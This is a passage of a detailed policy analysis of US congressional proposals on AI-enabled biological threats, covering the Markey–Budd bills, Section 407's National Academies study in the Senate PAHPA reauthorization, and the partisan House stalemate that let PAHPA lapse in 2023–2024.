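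A stronger case for the bill comes from measures that work against any pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends wastewater monitoring, genetic sequencing that can detect microbes nobody was looking for, and vaccine technologies that manufacturers can adapt to a new virus. HHS can start on these without knowing how capable chatbots are. On the same reasoning, existing law requires ASPR to hold exercises that include "unknown threats for which no countermeasures are available". But such broad measures are equally useful against natural outbreaks, so they belong in a general health security strategy and give little reason for a separate one on AI.

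On balance, HHS could sensibly have listed its duties and identified weaknesses in detection and treatment before the assessment was finished. The plan for mitigating particular AI risks did depend on the assessment, and 180 days was too short to run careful experiments and base a plan on them. The bill's fault was that it required the whole strategy only once. The National Health Security Strategy was a better model. In 2019 Congress required it to describe both potential threats and the process for meeting preparedness goals, and HHS must renew it every four years. A short first strategy, with a required revision after ASPR reported, would have met most of the objections on both sides.

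### Reintroduction as S. 501

S. 2346 expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025. Budd and Markey reintroduced it as S. 501 on 10 February 2025. The operative text in the Senate's official version is identical to that of S. 2346, including two unclosed brackets in a legal citation. The sponsors kept the 180-day deadline and still did not mention chemical weapons or require updates.

When Senators Ted Budd and Ed Markey reintroduced the bill in 2025, they changed the publicity more than the bill. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), an announcement from Budd's office, added a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had given instructions for a biological attack. It also repeated two examples from the 2023 announcement. One was the MIT classroom exercise, again without its caveats. The other was the study of AI-designed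 toxic compounds, which concerns chemical weapons. Both announcements date the study to 2019, but it appeared in 2022. Markey said that the bill, together with federal investment in research, would ensure that the government understood the risks of AI. The bill requires no research, and in 2023 the task of understanding those risks had belonged mainly to the Risk Assessment Act.

The Risk Assessment Act does not appear to have been reintroduced. The 2025 announcement mentions only the strategy bill, and AGORA lists the older act as defunct. Eshoo, who had sponsored it in the House, left Congress in January 2025. The nearest replacement is S. 4363, a different kind of proposal. According to a Congressional Research Service review of AI and biosecurity, updated in November 2026, it would have the next federal biodefense threat assessment examine the risks of engineering biology. The review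 discusses several current bills but does not mention S. 501.

Legilist, a bill-tracking site, lists no action on S. 501 after the day of its introduction, when the Senate referred it to the HELP Committee. Unless Congress acts first, the bill will expire in early January 2027.

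## The National Academies study in the Senate reauthorization bill

Section 407 of the HELP Committee's PAHPA renewal, S. 2333, would have required HHS to commission a study of AI from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit that advises the federal government. The committee did not copy either of the Markey–Budd bills into the renewal. Congress would have been more certain to receive an assessment than under the Risk Assessment Act, but it would have waited about two years for it, and no official would have had to keep studying AI afterwards.

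### The committee vote

Sanders, Cassidy and two other committee members, Bob Casey (D-Pennsylvania) and Mitt Romney (R-Utah), asked health officials and others for proposals in March 2023, according to a Senate HELP Committee notice (2023). Staff released a discussion draft on 3 July. Casey introduced the bill on 18 July with the other three senators as co-sponsors, and the committee approved it 17–3 on 20 July. Sanders reported it to the full Senate on 6 September, according to the official text, the U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023). The bill went no further after it was placed on the Senate calendar, the last action listed in LegiList's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023).

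Republicans Rand Paul, Mike Braun and Tommy Tuberville cast the three votes against the bill. Another Republican, Markwayne Mullin, voted "present", according to News From The States' *Preparation for pandemics, natural disasters updated in bill passed by U.S. Senate* (2023). Press accounts give no reasons for the three votes, but each senator had just lost an amendment. Paul wanted to bar federal money for gain-of-function research (experiments that make a virus more harmful or more transmissible) in China and to split the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases into three. Tuberville wanted the Senate to start confirming CDC directors immediately instead of in 2025. He argued that Americans had lost faith in the agency, the Washington Examiner reported. Braun wanted to stop the HHS Secretary from declaring a public health emergency over gun violence.

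The lost amendments are only a partial explanation, because Budd had co-written Braun's amendment and still voted for the bill. None of the three senators is on record objecting to the AI study.

### Compromises on prices, vouchers and foreign research

Each party's staff had floated a contentious proposal alongside the July discussion draft. The Democrats' proposal would have required companies that developed products with support from BARDA or the CDC to sell them at the lowest price charged in any of the G7 countries, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies. Axios (2023) and AABB's *Senate HELP Committee Releases Bipartisan PAHPA Reauthorization Discussion Draft* (2023) name the CDC, while the trade publication PharmaVoice names the National Institutes of Health (NIH) instead.

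Two drug industry trade groups objected to the rule. PharmaVoice reported that BIO expected it to shut down partnerships between government and companies, and that PhRMA said a similar NIH policy had discouraged collaboration in the 1990s. The committee replaced the rule with section 308 of the bill, which ordered a National Academies study of other ways to pay for drug development, such as prizes that would gradually replace patents.

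The Republicans' proposal, which Cassidy championed, concerned priority review vouchers. A company that wins approval for certain drugs, including countermeasures, receives a voucher, which it can use or sell, for faster review of a later drug. The countermeasure program was due to end on 30 September 2023. Cassidy wanted to extend it for five years and give successful companies an extra voucher that they could not sell. Sanders opposed including the program at all. His office did not explain why, but lobbyists told Axios that he considered it a handout to drug companies.

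The evidence supported caution about expanding the voucher program. The Government Accountability Office had reported that existing studies found vouchers had little or no effect on drug development. David Ridley, who helped devise the vouchers, told Axios that a larger supply could lower their price and weaken the incentive. The committee extended the program to 2028 without the extra voucher. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) describes the extension as Cassidy's provision and the prizes study as Sanders's. The two leaders appear to have made an even trade, each giving up a larger demand and keeping a smaller one.

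Research abroad took up much of the markup, according to Cruz and Rasouli's *House and Senate Committees Approve PAHPA Reauthorization Bills*. Paul argued that gain-of-function experiments had never led to a vaccine and that scientists could now develop mRNA vaccines quickly enough without them. His amendment failed 10–11 on party lines (Axios, 2023). Sanders said the amendment could jeopardize international collaboration and that the bill already dealt with the problem. He described a provision, negotiated with Cassidy, that would deny US medical research money for at least five years to any country the intelligence community considered dangerous.

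The provision, section 406, is much narrower than that description. It covers only research likely to involve enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential, or agents and toxins on a federal control list. Officials could lift the ban for a particular country after five years, and the President could waive it at the start of an outbreak.

### How AI entered the bill

Section 407 was already in the text that Casey introduced on 18 July, before the markup. Budd introduced the strategy bill that same day, and the Senate received the Risk Assessment Act the next day. If the drafters worked from the Markey–Budd bills, they must have had copies before the senators introduced them.

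At the markup, the committee adopted two amendments, both co-written by Budd. One, written with the Democrat Maggie Hassan, would have carried out the Government Accountability Office's recommendations on the stockpile. The other, written with the Democrat John Hickenlooper, would have created a Food and Drug Administration program for emerging pathogens. Neither concerned AI. The committee replaced the bill's full text when reporting it but left the wording of Section 407 unchanged.

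Markey claimed credit for the section. In a statement on the day of the vote, the Office of Senator Markey (2023) listed the study among his contributions and described it as "drawing from" the Risk Assessment Act. The wording supports his claim, because the first item required in the study and the official title that the U.S. Senate lists for the Risk Assessment Act both refer to "technical advancements in artificial intelligence". Both provisions also specifically mention open-source and large language models. However, Section 407 also covers gaps in the government's capabilities, a subject that appears in the strategy bill but not in the Risk Assessment Act, so the drafters may have used both.

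This does not show that the committee offered the study as a replacement for the two bills, or that the sponsors accepted it as one. Published accounts of the markup describe no bargain over AI, but they are incomplete. *Senate HELP advances PAHPA reauthorization bill* (Al-Faruque, 2023) mentions that members withdrew some amendments but does not say what they were. Markey still promoted both bills in his statement as "key pieces of legislation", so he had not publicly given them up.

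On both AI and gene synthesis, the committee's bill imposed lighter obligations than Markey's own bills did. That week he and Eshoo had introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required companies that make DNA to order to screen their products. The committee's bill only directed HHS to update its guidance on screening.

### What Section 407 required

HHS would have had to "seek to enter into a contract" with the National Academies within 45 days of enactment. The study would assess "potential vulnerabilities to health security" arising from the use or misuse of AI, now or in the future. It had to include:

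- an assessment of how advances in AI could create such vulnerabilities, including risks related to the development of, enhancement of or protection from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats;
- a description of what HHS's agencies, and other departments where relevant, are responsible for and able to do about them;
- a summary of the federal work already under way;
- any present or expected gaps in those responsibilities and capabilities;
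- recommendations for improving federal efforts.

Only the first item is about the technology. Most of the list concerns how well the government is organized to deal with it, which a panel could establish largely from documents and interviews with officials. The section doesn't call for experiments to measure how much AI adds to someone's ability to make a weapon. It also doesn't distinguish chatbots from design tools, though its wording is broad enough to cover both.

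The phrase "use or misuse" would have let the panel consider accidents as well as attacks. "Enhancement" explicitly covers changes to existing pathogens. "Protection from" is harder to interpret. It presumably refers to AI that helps an attacker defeat a vaccine or a detection system, but it could also include unreliable AI tools that defenders use.

The Risk Assessment Act covered only biological and chemical dangers. Adding radiological and nuclear threats brought the study into line with PAHPA but probably had little practical value. Expertise on nuclear weapons is mainly in the Energy and Defense Departments, and the hardest part of making such a weapon is obtaining the material, which no chatbot can supply. A sensible panel would have dealt with the subject briefly and spent most of its time on biology.

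The section required two reports, both for the HELP Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. The National Academies would deliver the study within two years of the contract date. Within another year, HHS would describe the actions it had taken to "mitigate and monitor" the risks of misuse the study identified.

Section 407 would not have required HHS to carry out the recommendations or explain why it rejected any of them. Section 403 of the same bill, by contrast, would have ordered a review of the rules on risky biological research and required the President to identify any findings or recommendations he disagreed with. A similar requirement in Section 407 would have made the HHS report much more useful, because Congress could have seen whether the department had ignored a recommendation or had a reason for rejecting it.

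### The timetable

If Congress had enacted the bill on 30 September 2023, HHS would have had until 14 November 2023 to seek a contract. If HHS had signed a contract that day, the National Academies' report would have been due by 14 November 2025 and the HHS report as late as 14 November 2026.

These dates could have slipped because the section requires HHS to *seek* a contract but sets no date for signing one, and the two years begin only once there is a contract. Three months of negotiation would have moved the deadlines to February 2026 for the study and February 2027 for the HHS report.

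The two years allowed for the prizes study in section 308 run from enactment, so that study does not have this weakness. Section 308 also authorizes $3 million, whereas section 407 authorizes nothing for the AI study. HHS would have had to find the money elsewhere in its budget, which could easily have caused a delay. The drafters plainly knew how to give the same institution a firmer, better-funded order. Sanders, who chaired the committee, wanted the prizes study, which may explain the difference.

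### Comparison with the Markey–Budd bills

The dates in the table assume enactment on 30 September 2023 and, for Section 407, a contract signed by the 45-day deadline.

| | Risk Assessment Act | Strategy bill | Section 407 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | ASPR | HHS Secretary | National Academies |
| What Congress must receive | Nothing; a summary is optional | A strategy | A study, then an HHS report |
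| Threats named | Biological and chemical | Biological weapons and treatment-resistant microbes, at a minimum | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Accidents | Covered | Not clearly covered | Covered |
| First result for Congress | 2026, if ASPR used the National Health Security Strategy | By 28 March 2024 | By 14 November 2025 |
| Continuing duty | ASPR assesses AI risks | ASPR coordinates responses under the strategy | None |

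Of the three provisions, Section 407 would have required the least of the government. HHS would have had to sign a contract and later write a report, but not build its own expertise or prepare for an attack. The Markey–Budd bills would have given ASPR permanent duties.

But the National Academies study was the only proposal that would have guaranteed Congress an assessment of the danger, and unlike the strategy bill, it put the assessment before the response.

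### For and against an outside study

Reporters at the markup recorded no debate on Section 407, so the arguments have to be inferred from its terms and the politics around the bill. One advantage of using the National Academies is their independence. Most of the required contents concern the performance of HHS and other departments, and ASPR would have had an interest in the answer if asked to list its own failings. The National Academies could also have brought together biologists, computer scientists and weapons specialists for a single study, whereas ASPR would have had to hire them or borrow them from other agencies.

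A study with no authorized funding and no effect on any company was also easier to pass than a larger policy change. PharmaVoice reported that Richard Burr, a former senator, and Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, had argued publicly that only a "lean" renewal with few policy changes could succeed. More than 200 groups had asked Congress to include the PASTEUR Act, which would pay companies a flat annual fee for new antibiotics at a total cost of about $6 billion, but neither chamber's bill contained it.

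The main argument against the National Academies study is that a single study would soon have become outdated. ASPR could have repeated its tests as new models appeared, but the National Academies' contract would have ended once they delivered their report. An update would have required a new law from Congress or a new decision by HHS.

Access to information was another problem. Section 407 gives the National Academies neither ASPR's existing links to the intelligence and defense agencies nor a right to inspect private models. Unlike the strategy bill, it also has no provisions for handling sensitive findings. A panel without special access would have relied heavily on published research, which was sparse in 2023.

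Members may also treat a study as a substitute for a decision. The committee did this on drug prices, giving Sanders a study because it would not adopt his rule. There is no evidence of a similar dispute over AI, and the government knew too little in 2023 to choose detailed countermeasures. Still, the AI study would have given members a reason to postpone further legislation until late 2025.

An outside study would have been most useful as a check on a permanent assessment at ASPR. The panel could have judged the department's methods and organization while ASPR kept testing new models. As the bill's only provision on AI, the study was worth having but would have left most of the work undone. It was also the part of that work Congress could most easily do without, since the National Academies later studied AI and biology without being directed to by this bill.

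### The other biosecurity sections

Section 407 was the last section of a title called "Strengthening Biosecurity", which negotiators later left out of the December 2024 package. The title's other sections don't mention AI, but some would have done more than the study to hinder a person who used AI to plan an attack, because they dealt with the physical materials an attacker would need.

Gene synthesis screening is the most relevant, because ordering DNA from a supplier is one way to start turning a computer design into an organism. Section 405 gave HHS a year to update its guidance for these suppliers. The Senate HELP Committee's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, a summary of the bill, dates the existing guidance to 2010. The new version would advise suppliers on checking customers and the sequences they order, keeping records, and building safeguards into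 the machines that make DNA. HHS would also maintain a list of sequences of concern and take public suggestions for it.

These measures would help against a beginner who learns from a chatbot which known virus to order, but they would be less reliable against an expert with a design tool, whose new sequence might not resemble anything on a list. Section 405 would have partly addressed this by letting HHS recommend screening for any sequence that may contribute to toxicity or the ability to cause disease. But the guidance would have been voluntary, so a customer refused by one supplier could have tried another that did not screen.

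Section 401 dealt with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. It would have extended the program's list to agents that carry disease-causing genes from a listed agent, close genetic relatives of listed agents, and synthetic agents with a listed agent's harmful characteristics. Covering agents by their effects, as well as by name or ancestry, matters for AI because a design tool might produce a different sequence with the same effect. HHS could have exempted agents that did not meet the program's criteria. An agent unlike anything on the list would still have been outside the program until HHS added it.

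Section 401 would also have strengthened the screening of DNA orders by putting certain pieces of genetic material on the select agent list, including any that encode components contributing to a listed agent's ability to cause disease or to spread. The guidance under section 405 would have had to cover compliance with the select agent rules, so suppliers would have had legal obligations for some orders as well as voluntary advice.

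Laboratory incident reporting has less to do with AI. Section 402 would have given HHS three years to set up a confidential, voluntary system through which laboratory workers could anonymously report accidents and near-accidents. Officials could not have used the reports in enforcement or prosecution. The system might have revealed a pattern of accidents in legitimate laboratories testing AI-designed organisms, but it would not have exposed people planning an attack, because they would not file reports.

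The review of research rules under section 403 might have mattered more in the long run. A federal advisory board would have proposed a single framework for overseeing risky biological research. The framework could have covered work without federal funding, which many existing policies do not cover. Such work might include a private company's use of a design tool. But the board would have had four years to begin the review, and the President another year after its recommendations to respond, so on the same assumed enactment date, Congress might not have received a plan until late 2028 or later.

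## The House reauthorization bills and the lapse of September 2023

The HELP Committee's bill, which included a study of AI, also had to pass the House, where the renewal became a partisan fight. On 19 July 2023, the day before the Senate committee acted, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved two renewal bills on party-line votes, but neither reached the House floor. As far as the published texts and summaries show, neither bill mentioned AI as introduced.

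### Two bills for one law

Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, introduced both House bills on 30 June 2023. NACCHO, the association of local health departments, said the House was splitting PAHPA into two parts. H.R. 4421, the Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act, covered ASPR's programs, including the stockpile and BARDA. H.R. 4420, the Preparedness and Response Reauthorization Act, covered CDC programs. Cruz and Rasouli misprint the bill numbers as H.R. 4220 and H.R. 4221.

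H.R. 4421, the *Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), would mostly have renewed the existing law through fiscal year 2028, with some new duties for ASPR. ASPR would have taken charge of the stockpile, with the CDC moving to a coordinating role. ASPR would also have had a year to write a plan for producing and distributing diagnostic tests in an emergency, and would have updated it at least every three years. BARDA would have gained explicit authority to work on countermeasures for whole families of viruses, including methods that do not depend on knowing the exact pathogen in advance. Such methods would help against an AI-designed virus as much as a natural one, though nothing in the bill suggests it was written with AI in mind.

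### The party-line votes

The Health Subcommittee sent both bills to the full committee on 13 July, H.R. 4421 by 17–11 and H.R. 4420 by 16–12. The subcommittee's Republican majority first rejected amendments to H.R. 4421 that would have made the origin of drug ingredients more transparent and required manufacturers to report sustained spikes in demand for critical medicines. Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat, also tried to amend H.R. 4420 to include a measure on sharing public health data, but failed.

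The full committee approved H.R. 4421 by 28–23 six days later, according to Congress Docket's *Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act* (2023). It also approved H.R. 4420, after adopting an amendment by Jeff Duncan, a South Carolina Republican, that kept authorized funding for CDC programs at existing levels. As introduced, H.R. 4420 would have raised grants to state and local health departments from $685 million to $735 million a year, according to LegiPlex's *Preparedness and Response Reauthorization Act* (2023). Duncan's amendment passed 26–22, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 17* (2023) shows that no member crossed party lines. Crenshaw voted for the amendment and Eshoo voted against it, a day after they introduced the Risk Assessment Act together.

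Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, offered a complete replacement that Democrats had released the night before, but the committee rejected it. The replacement kept much of Hudson's text on ASPR, increased some of the funding and added a title on shortages of drugs and medical devices. The table gives three of the annual funding authorizations, in millions of dollars, from H.R. 4421 and the Democrats' version, the *Protecting Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

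| Program | Existing law, 2023 | H.R. 4421 | Democratic alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | 750 | 965 | 1,963 |
| BARDA | 611.7 | 950 | 950 |
| ASPR's initiatives against particular threats | 250 | 328 | 328 |

The parties agreed on two of these three figures. The Democrats wanted about twice as much for the stockpile. They would also have authorized $500 million a year for hospital preparedness, while H.R. 4421 kept the existing amount. Eshoo, the senior Democrat on the Health Subcommittee, accused Republicans of locking public health programs into "five years of underfunding". That was a fairer description of H.R. 4420 after Duncan's amendment than of H.R. 4421, which raised several of ASPR's authorizations substantially. But an authorization only permits spending, so a higher one does not show whether a program would have received more than Congress was already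 giving it.

By contrast, the previous renewal had broad support in the House, which passed a version by 367–9 in December 2018, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 449*. In 2019, Eshoo herself moved to pass a revised bill under suspension of the rules, according to the Congressional Record's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Advancing Innovation Act of 2019*. This fast procedure requires a two-thirds majority, so it suits bills with support in both parties.

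### Whether the House considered AI

H.R. 4421, as introduced, does not contain the word "artificial". Its closest provision to AI is a clause that would have added protection against "cybersecurity threats" to the preparedness goals in the National Health Security Strategy. The bill would also have created a committee to advise the body that decides which threats need countermeasures. It reserved seats for experts in countermeasure development, stockpiling, supply chains and disaster medicine, but none for a specialist in AI.

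Adding either AI proposal to Hudson's bill, H.R. 4421, would have required only a page or two of drafting. The bill already amended the National Health Security Strategy, where the Risk Assessment Act suggested publishing a summary of ASPR's findings. It also amended ASPR's list of duties in section 2811(b)(4), which the strategy bill would have changed, and renewed funding under subsection (f), whose wording the Risk Assessment Act reused.

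The Democratic alternative lists no section on AI either. This is more surprising, because Eshoo led it with Schrier and all 23 Democrats on the committee supported it. House staff produced the draft on the afternoon of 18 July, the same day Eshoo and Crenshaw introduced the Risk Assessment Act. In the markup remarks her party published, Eshoo objected to low funding and to restrictions on preparedness officials but did not mention AI.

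The published accounts describe no amendments that mentioned AI. Axios (2023) reports that Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, offered and then withdrew the VALID Act, which concerned the regulation of diagnostic tests. The other reported amendments dealt with funding, drug supply and data. The accounts do not list every amendment, and the committee changed H.R. 4421 before approving it, so a brief reference to AI could have gone unreported. A serious attempt to attach the Eshoo–Crenshaw bill would probably have been reported, since both sponsors sat on the committee and their offices had just publicized the bill.

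Timing is the most likely reason for the omission. Hudson introduced his bills almost three weeks before Eshoo and Crenshaw introduced the AI bill, and the subcommittee finished with his bills five days before that introduction. The full committee referred the AI bill to the subcommittee on 21 July, two days after the full committee's markup. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 15 Bills, Full Committee* (2023) lists a bill of Eshoo's on premature births and two of Crenshaw's, on primary care and children's hospitals, so both sponsors were able to get bills considered. All three had already gone through the subcommittee.

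Hostility to AI legislation is a poor explanation. On 27 July the same committee voted 50–0 for the AI Accountability Act, which proposed a Commerce Department study of how to hold AI systems accountable, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2023). The bill did not address biology, and a unanimous vote for a study is weak evidence of support for a permanent program. But the vote shows that members of both parties were willing to support a modest AI bill.

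The final law could therefore still have included an AI provision, despite the House committee's silence on the subject. Negotiators could have taken section 407 from the Senate bill or replaced it with the stronger Eshoo–Crenshaw language, but the House was not ready to negotiate with the Senate.

### The dispute over drug shortages

Democrats wanted PAHPA to deal with shortages of ordinary medicines, including drugs for children with cancer. Shortages were at a five-year high, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Committee Republicans Head Home Without Acting on the National Drug Shortage* (2023). DeGette and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, described parents in their districts who feared that their children's treatment would run out. They argued that a country that cannot supply basic drugs in a normal year will do worse in an emergency. They also had a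 tactical reason for using PAHPA, which had a deadline and a good chance of passing, unlike a separate bill on shortages.

The title on shortages in Schrier's alternative shows what the Democrats had in mind. Its sections covered:

- longer expiration dates for life-saving drugs;
- fuller reporting by manufacturers of the amounts they make;
- labels naming a drug's original manufacturer and giving information about its supply chain;
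- notice to regulators when demand for critical medicines rises;
- notice of device shortages, and plans for managing risks to the supply of devices;
- recalls of unsafe drugs.

Republicans said they wanted a renewal with few additions, and that PAHPA was the wrong place to expand the Food and Drug Administration's powers. According to BIO, the biotechnology trade group, they also called the reporting amendments cumbersome and inefficient. BIO agreed, and welcomed that the House bill left out "burdensome" shortage policies. The Paragon Health Institute had likewise advised Congress to favor private-sector solutions to supply problems.

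McMorris Rodgers promised to work with Democrats on a separate draft about shortages. Democrats doubted it would lead anywhere soon, and DeGette complained that the draft was due only a week before a six-week recess. Hudson said, "It takes two partners to reach bipartisanship," and appealed to the Democrats to return to negotiations.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. Extra reporting can reveal a coming shortage, but it cannot alone make companies manufacture an unprofitable drug, and a dispute over a drug regulator's powers could easily delay programs that had little to do with it. However, the Republicans' test of relevance was hard to apply consistently, because hospitals in a pandemic need antibiotics and anesthetics as well as specialized countermeasures. The HELP Committee had also voted 17–3 for a bill that included language on shortages, so partisanship did not rule out including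 shortage proposals in a renewal.

The principle that a renewal should be clean, with no new provisions, could also have counted against a new study of AI. The study was much less likely to provoke a fight, however, because it placed no burden on companies. No Republican on the committee is recorded as applying the argument to AI.

By September the dispute had spoiled what had looked like an easy renewal. In its *Federal Health Care Legislative Agenda* (2023), the law firm Faegre Drinker identified the dispute as the main difficulty in the House and said it had "chilled" an area where the parties were expected to cooperate.

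### The conservatives' demands

Republican leaders had a second problem within their own party. On 2 August 2023 Chip Roy, a Texas Republican in the hard-line House Freedom Caucus, led a letter asking Speaker Kevin McCarthy to keep the renewal off the floor unless it met a list of conditions. Press reports of the letter describe these demands:

- a return to pre-pandemic levels of funding;
- an independent commission on vaccine liability and effectiveness;
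- compensation for people who said COVID-19 vaccines had harmed them;
- the release of certain COVID-19 data;
- an end to the remaining COVID-19 vaccine mandates;
- a ban on federal money for gain-of-function research;
- Senate confirmation of the CDC director;
- an assertion of US sovereignty over the World Health Organization.

According to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans lay out demands in latest spending fight*, Roy said the list was incomplete, so meeting every demand on it might not have secured the group's votes. None of the reported demands concerns AI.

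The leadership could have met some of these conditions easily. The committee had already approved a separate bill requiring the Senate to confirm the CDC director sooner. *Republicans Demand McCarthy Reform Pandemic Response Legislation* (Olohan, 2023) lists this measure among the group's conditions. Funding was much harder to agree on. H.R. 4421 would have raised BARDA's authorization by more than half, while Roy's group wanted cuts and the Democrats thought the Republican bills provided too little money.

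This left McMorris Rodgers's committee needing either Roy's allies or the Democrats to pass its bill, and concessions to either group risked losing votes from the other. The Republican majority was very narrow, so a bill without Democratic support needed nearly every Republican. A bipartisan bill could have passed without Roy's allies, but Democrats would support one only if it addressed drug shortages, which the committee's Republicans had refused to do.

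Liability was a particularly awkward subject because PAHPA relies on companies to make products that may have no ordinary market. A commission would only have studied the question, but a firm considering a contract for a new vaccine might have seen it as a sign that Congress would later reduce its legal protection. Roy himself wanted more than a study, and in March 2024 he introduced a bill to let people hold COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers liable for losses, according to his office's *Rep. Roy fights to remove federal liability protections for COVID-19 vaccines* (2024).

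### The change of Speaker

The deadline fell during a crisis over government funding. Faegre Drinker had warned on 6 September that McCarthy might lose the speakership if he relied on Democratic votes for a stopgap spending law. He relied on them on 30 September, and the House removed him three days later. It could do almost no legislative business until it elected Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, as speaker on 25 October.

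Johnson's election does not seem to have broken the deadlock. In mid-November an anonymous lobbyist who favored renewal told Axios (*Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics*) that House Republicans had hardly taken part in negotiations and "won't commit to anything". The lobbyist thought the Freedom Caucus was probably the reason, and that the leaders did not know whether they had the votes. These remarks come from one advocate who was guessing at the leaders' motives, but they fit the position the leaders were in.

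In November, Roy also complained to reporters about reauthorizations that are "popped into all of these big bills", where members may not notice what they contain. This objection was a larger threat to the AI proposals than anything in his August letter. The proposals depended on PAHPA for passage, and if PAHPA could not pass alone, it would have to be included in a larger bill of the kind Roy disliked.

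More than 100 organizations wrote to congressional leaders that week to ask for a five-year renewal before the end of 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had endorsed the Risk Assessment Act in July, organized the letter. The letter had no visible effect on the House negotiations.

### Why the Senate bill stayed on the calendar

The Senate could have passed S. 2333 without waiting for the House. From September 2023 the bill was on the Senate's calendar, a list of bills that are ready for debate but have no guaranteed date for it.

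Press reports on the stalled renewal focus on the House and do not directly explain the Senate's inaction, so the reasons have to be inferred. One is procedural. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but three members of the HELP Committee had voted against this one, and one of them, Rand Paul, had lost amendments he cared about. A single objection would have forced the leaders to spend several days of floor time on the bill in a month when they also had to prevent a government shutdown.

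The other reason is that a Senate vote would have achieved little on its own. The House had no agreed position, and its leaders could not promise to take up the Senate's text, so the bill was further from passage than its strong committee vote made it seem. Passing the bill might have put pressure on House leaders, and it would have put the Senate on record in favor of the AI study. But taking it to the floor would also have let the whole Senate amend the HELP Committee's compromises on drug prices and vouchers, even though the bill was unlikely to become law.

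### What expired and what continued

Most of the PAHPA provisions that lapsed on 30 September 2023 had authorized specific sums for fiscal years 2019 through 2023, for programs such as the stockpile, BARDA, the disaster medical teams and the volunteer Medical Reserve Corps. The programs themselves remained in law, and Congress kept funding them through annual appropriations and stopgap laws. ASPR also kept its office and standing duties, including the national security threat assessment that the Risk Assessment Act would have expanded to cover AI.

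A smaller group of provisions had real end dates. The text of H.R. 4421 identifies several of them because it would have moved each from 2023 to 2028:

- the advisory committees on the needs of children, older people and people with disabilities in disasters;
- a rule setting aside part of the hospital preparedness money for regional systems;
- a demonstration project for those regional systems.

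The power to reassign state health staff in an emergency and a special power to appoint people to the disaster medical teams were also set to expire in 2023. H.R. 4421 would have made the appointment power permanent.

Some PAHPA provisions were set to last beyond September 2023. BARDA had an exemption from public disclosure rules that protected sensitive information, and companies had an antitrust exemption that let them cooperate on countermeasures. Congress had set both to end on 19 December 2023, 17 years after PAHPA became law. A pilot program helping states build their own medical stockpiles had funding authority through 2024.

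Congress temporarily extended the provisions whose loss would have caused immediate trouble. A stopgap law in November 2023 extended certain authorities for BARDA, ASPR and the disaster medical teams until 19 January 2024, according to Axios' *PAHPA outlook no clearer after CR* (2023). In March 2024 Congress extended seven provisions to the end of that year. The extensions mostly concerned HHS's powers to respond to disasters and the two exemptions for companies. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the few provisions that were temporarily extended from the many that expired in September 2023.

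### Why delay looked cheap

Members had reason to think that they could miss the deadline without much harm. The first two renewals were both late, but the stockpile stayed open and BARDA kept working each time. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill for the second renewal in July 2018, and in December the House passed a larger package containing the renewal, according to AONL (2018), an organization of nurse leaders. The authorizations from 2013 had expired by then, and a final law did not follow until June 2019.

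McMorris Rodgers drew the opposite lesson from this history, noting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Republicans' *Subcommittee Markup Recap* (2023) that the programs had expired before and calling their timely renewal her "top priority". But she could not make the consequences of missing the deadline more serious for her colleagues. Faegre Drinker's list of Congress's ordinary options that autumn included letting an authorization lapse while still funding the program, along with a full renewal and a short extension.

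Delay did little harm to existing programs, because an appropriation can keep BARDA running and a stopgap can preserve an antitrust exemption. But neither creates a study that no law has yet ordered. Each extension therefore reduced the pressure for a full renewal without advancing the AI provisions or the other new policies in the House and Senate bills. If the lapse had shut down the stockpile, the leaders of both parties would have had to settle their differences within days, and section 407 might well have passed as a minor part of the settlement.

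The loss was also hard to see, since nobody can point to a service that stopped because HHS did not commission a study of AI. Hospitals and drug companies lobbied to keep their programs or legal protections, but the AI provisions had no existing beneficiaries, and a few research and policy organizations supported them.

### The stalemate to October 2024

A year after the deadline, in October 2024, Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* reported that House Republicans and Democrats were still divided over drug shortages and that conservatives were likely to keep resisting. Roy's office did not respond when Axios asked whether he would try to block a renewal. A lobbyist thought Congress might extend the surviving provisions for another two years, which an advocate, possibly the same person, had also predicted in November 2023.

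Axios expected that PAHPA could pass only as part of a large health package in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. An AI provision would have had to survive negotiations over both PAHPA and the rest of the package.

The shortage dispute and Roy's demands may not account for the whole delay. The SUPPORT Act, which funds programs against opioid addiction, had also expired in September 2023. The Energy and Commerce Committee had unanimously approved its renewal at the same July markup, but that bill stalled too. Axios attributed this mainly to the lack of a larger bill to carry it, though members also disagreed about access to methadone. A PAHPA renewal with full bipartisan support might also have waited a year for floor time. But it would have been easier to add to a spending law in March 2024, when Congress was already extending parts of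 PAHPA, because Congress would not have had to settle a policy dispute first.

No one quoted in press reports during these fifteen months named the AI provisions as an obstacle, and no member of Congress, company or trade group was reported as opposing them. Some may have objected privately, and the proposals might have drawn objections if they had come closer to passing. By October 2024, no House committee or floor vote had required members to take a position on them.

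## The December 2024 spending package and later attempts at renewal

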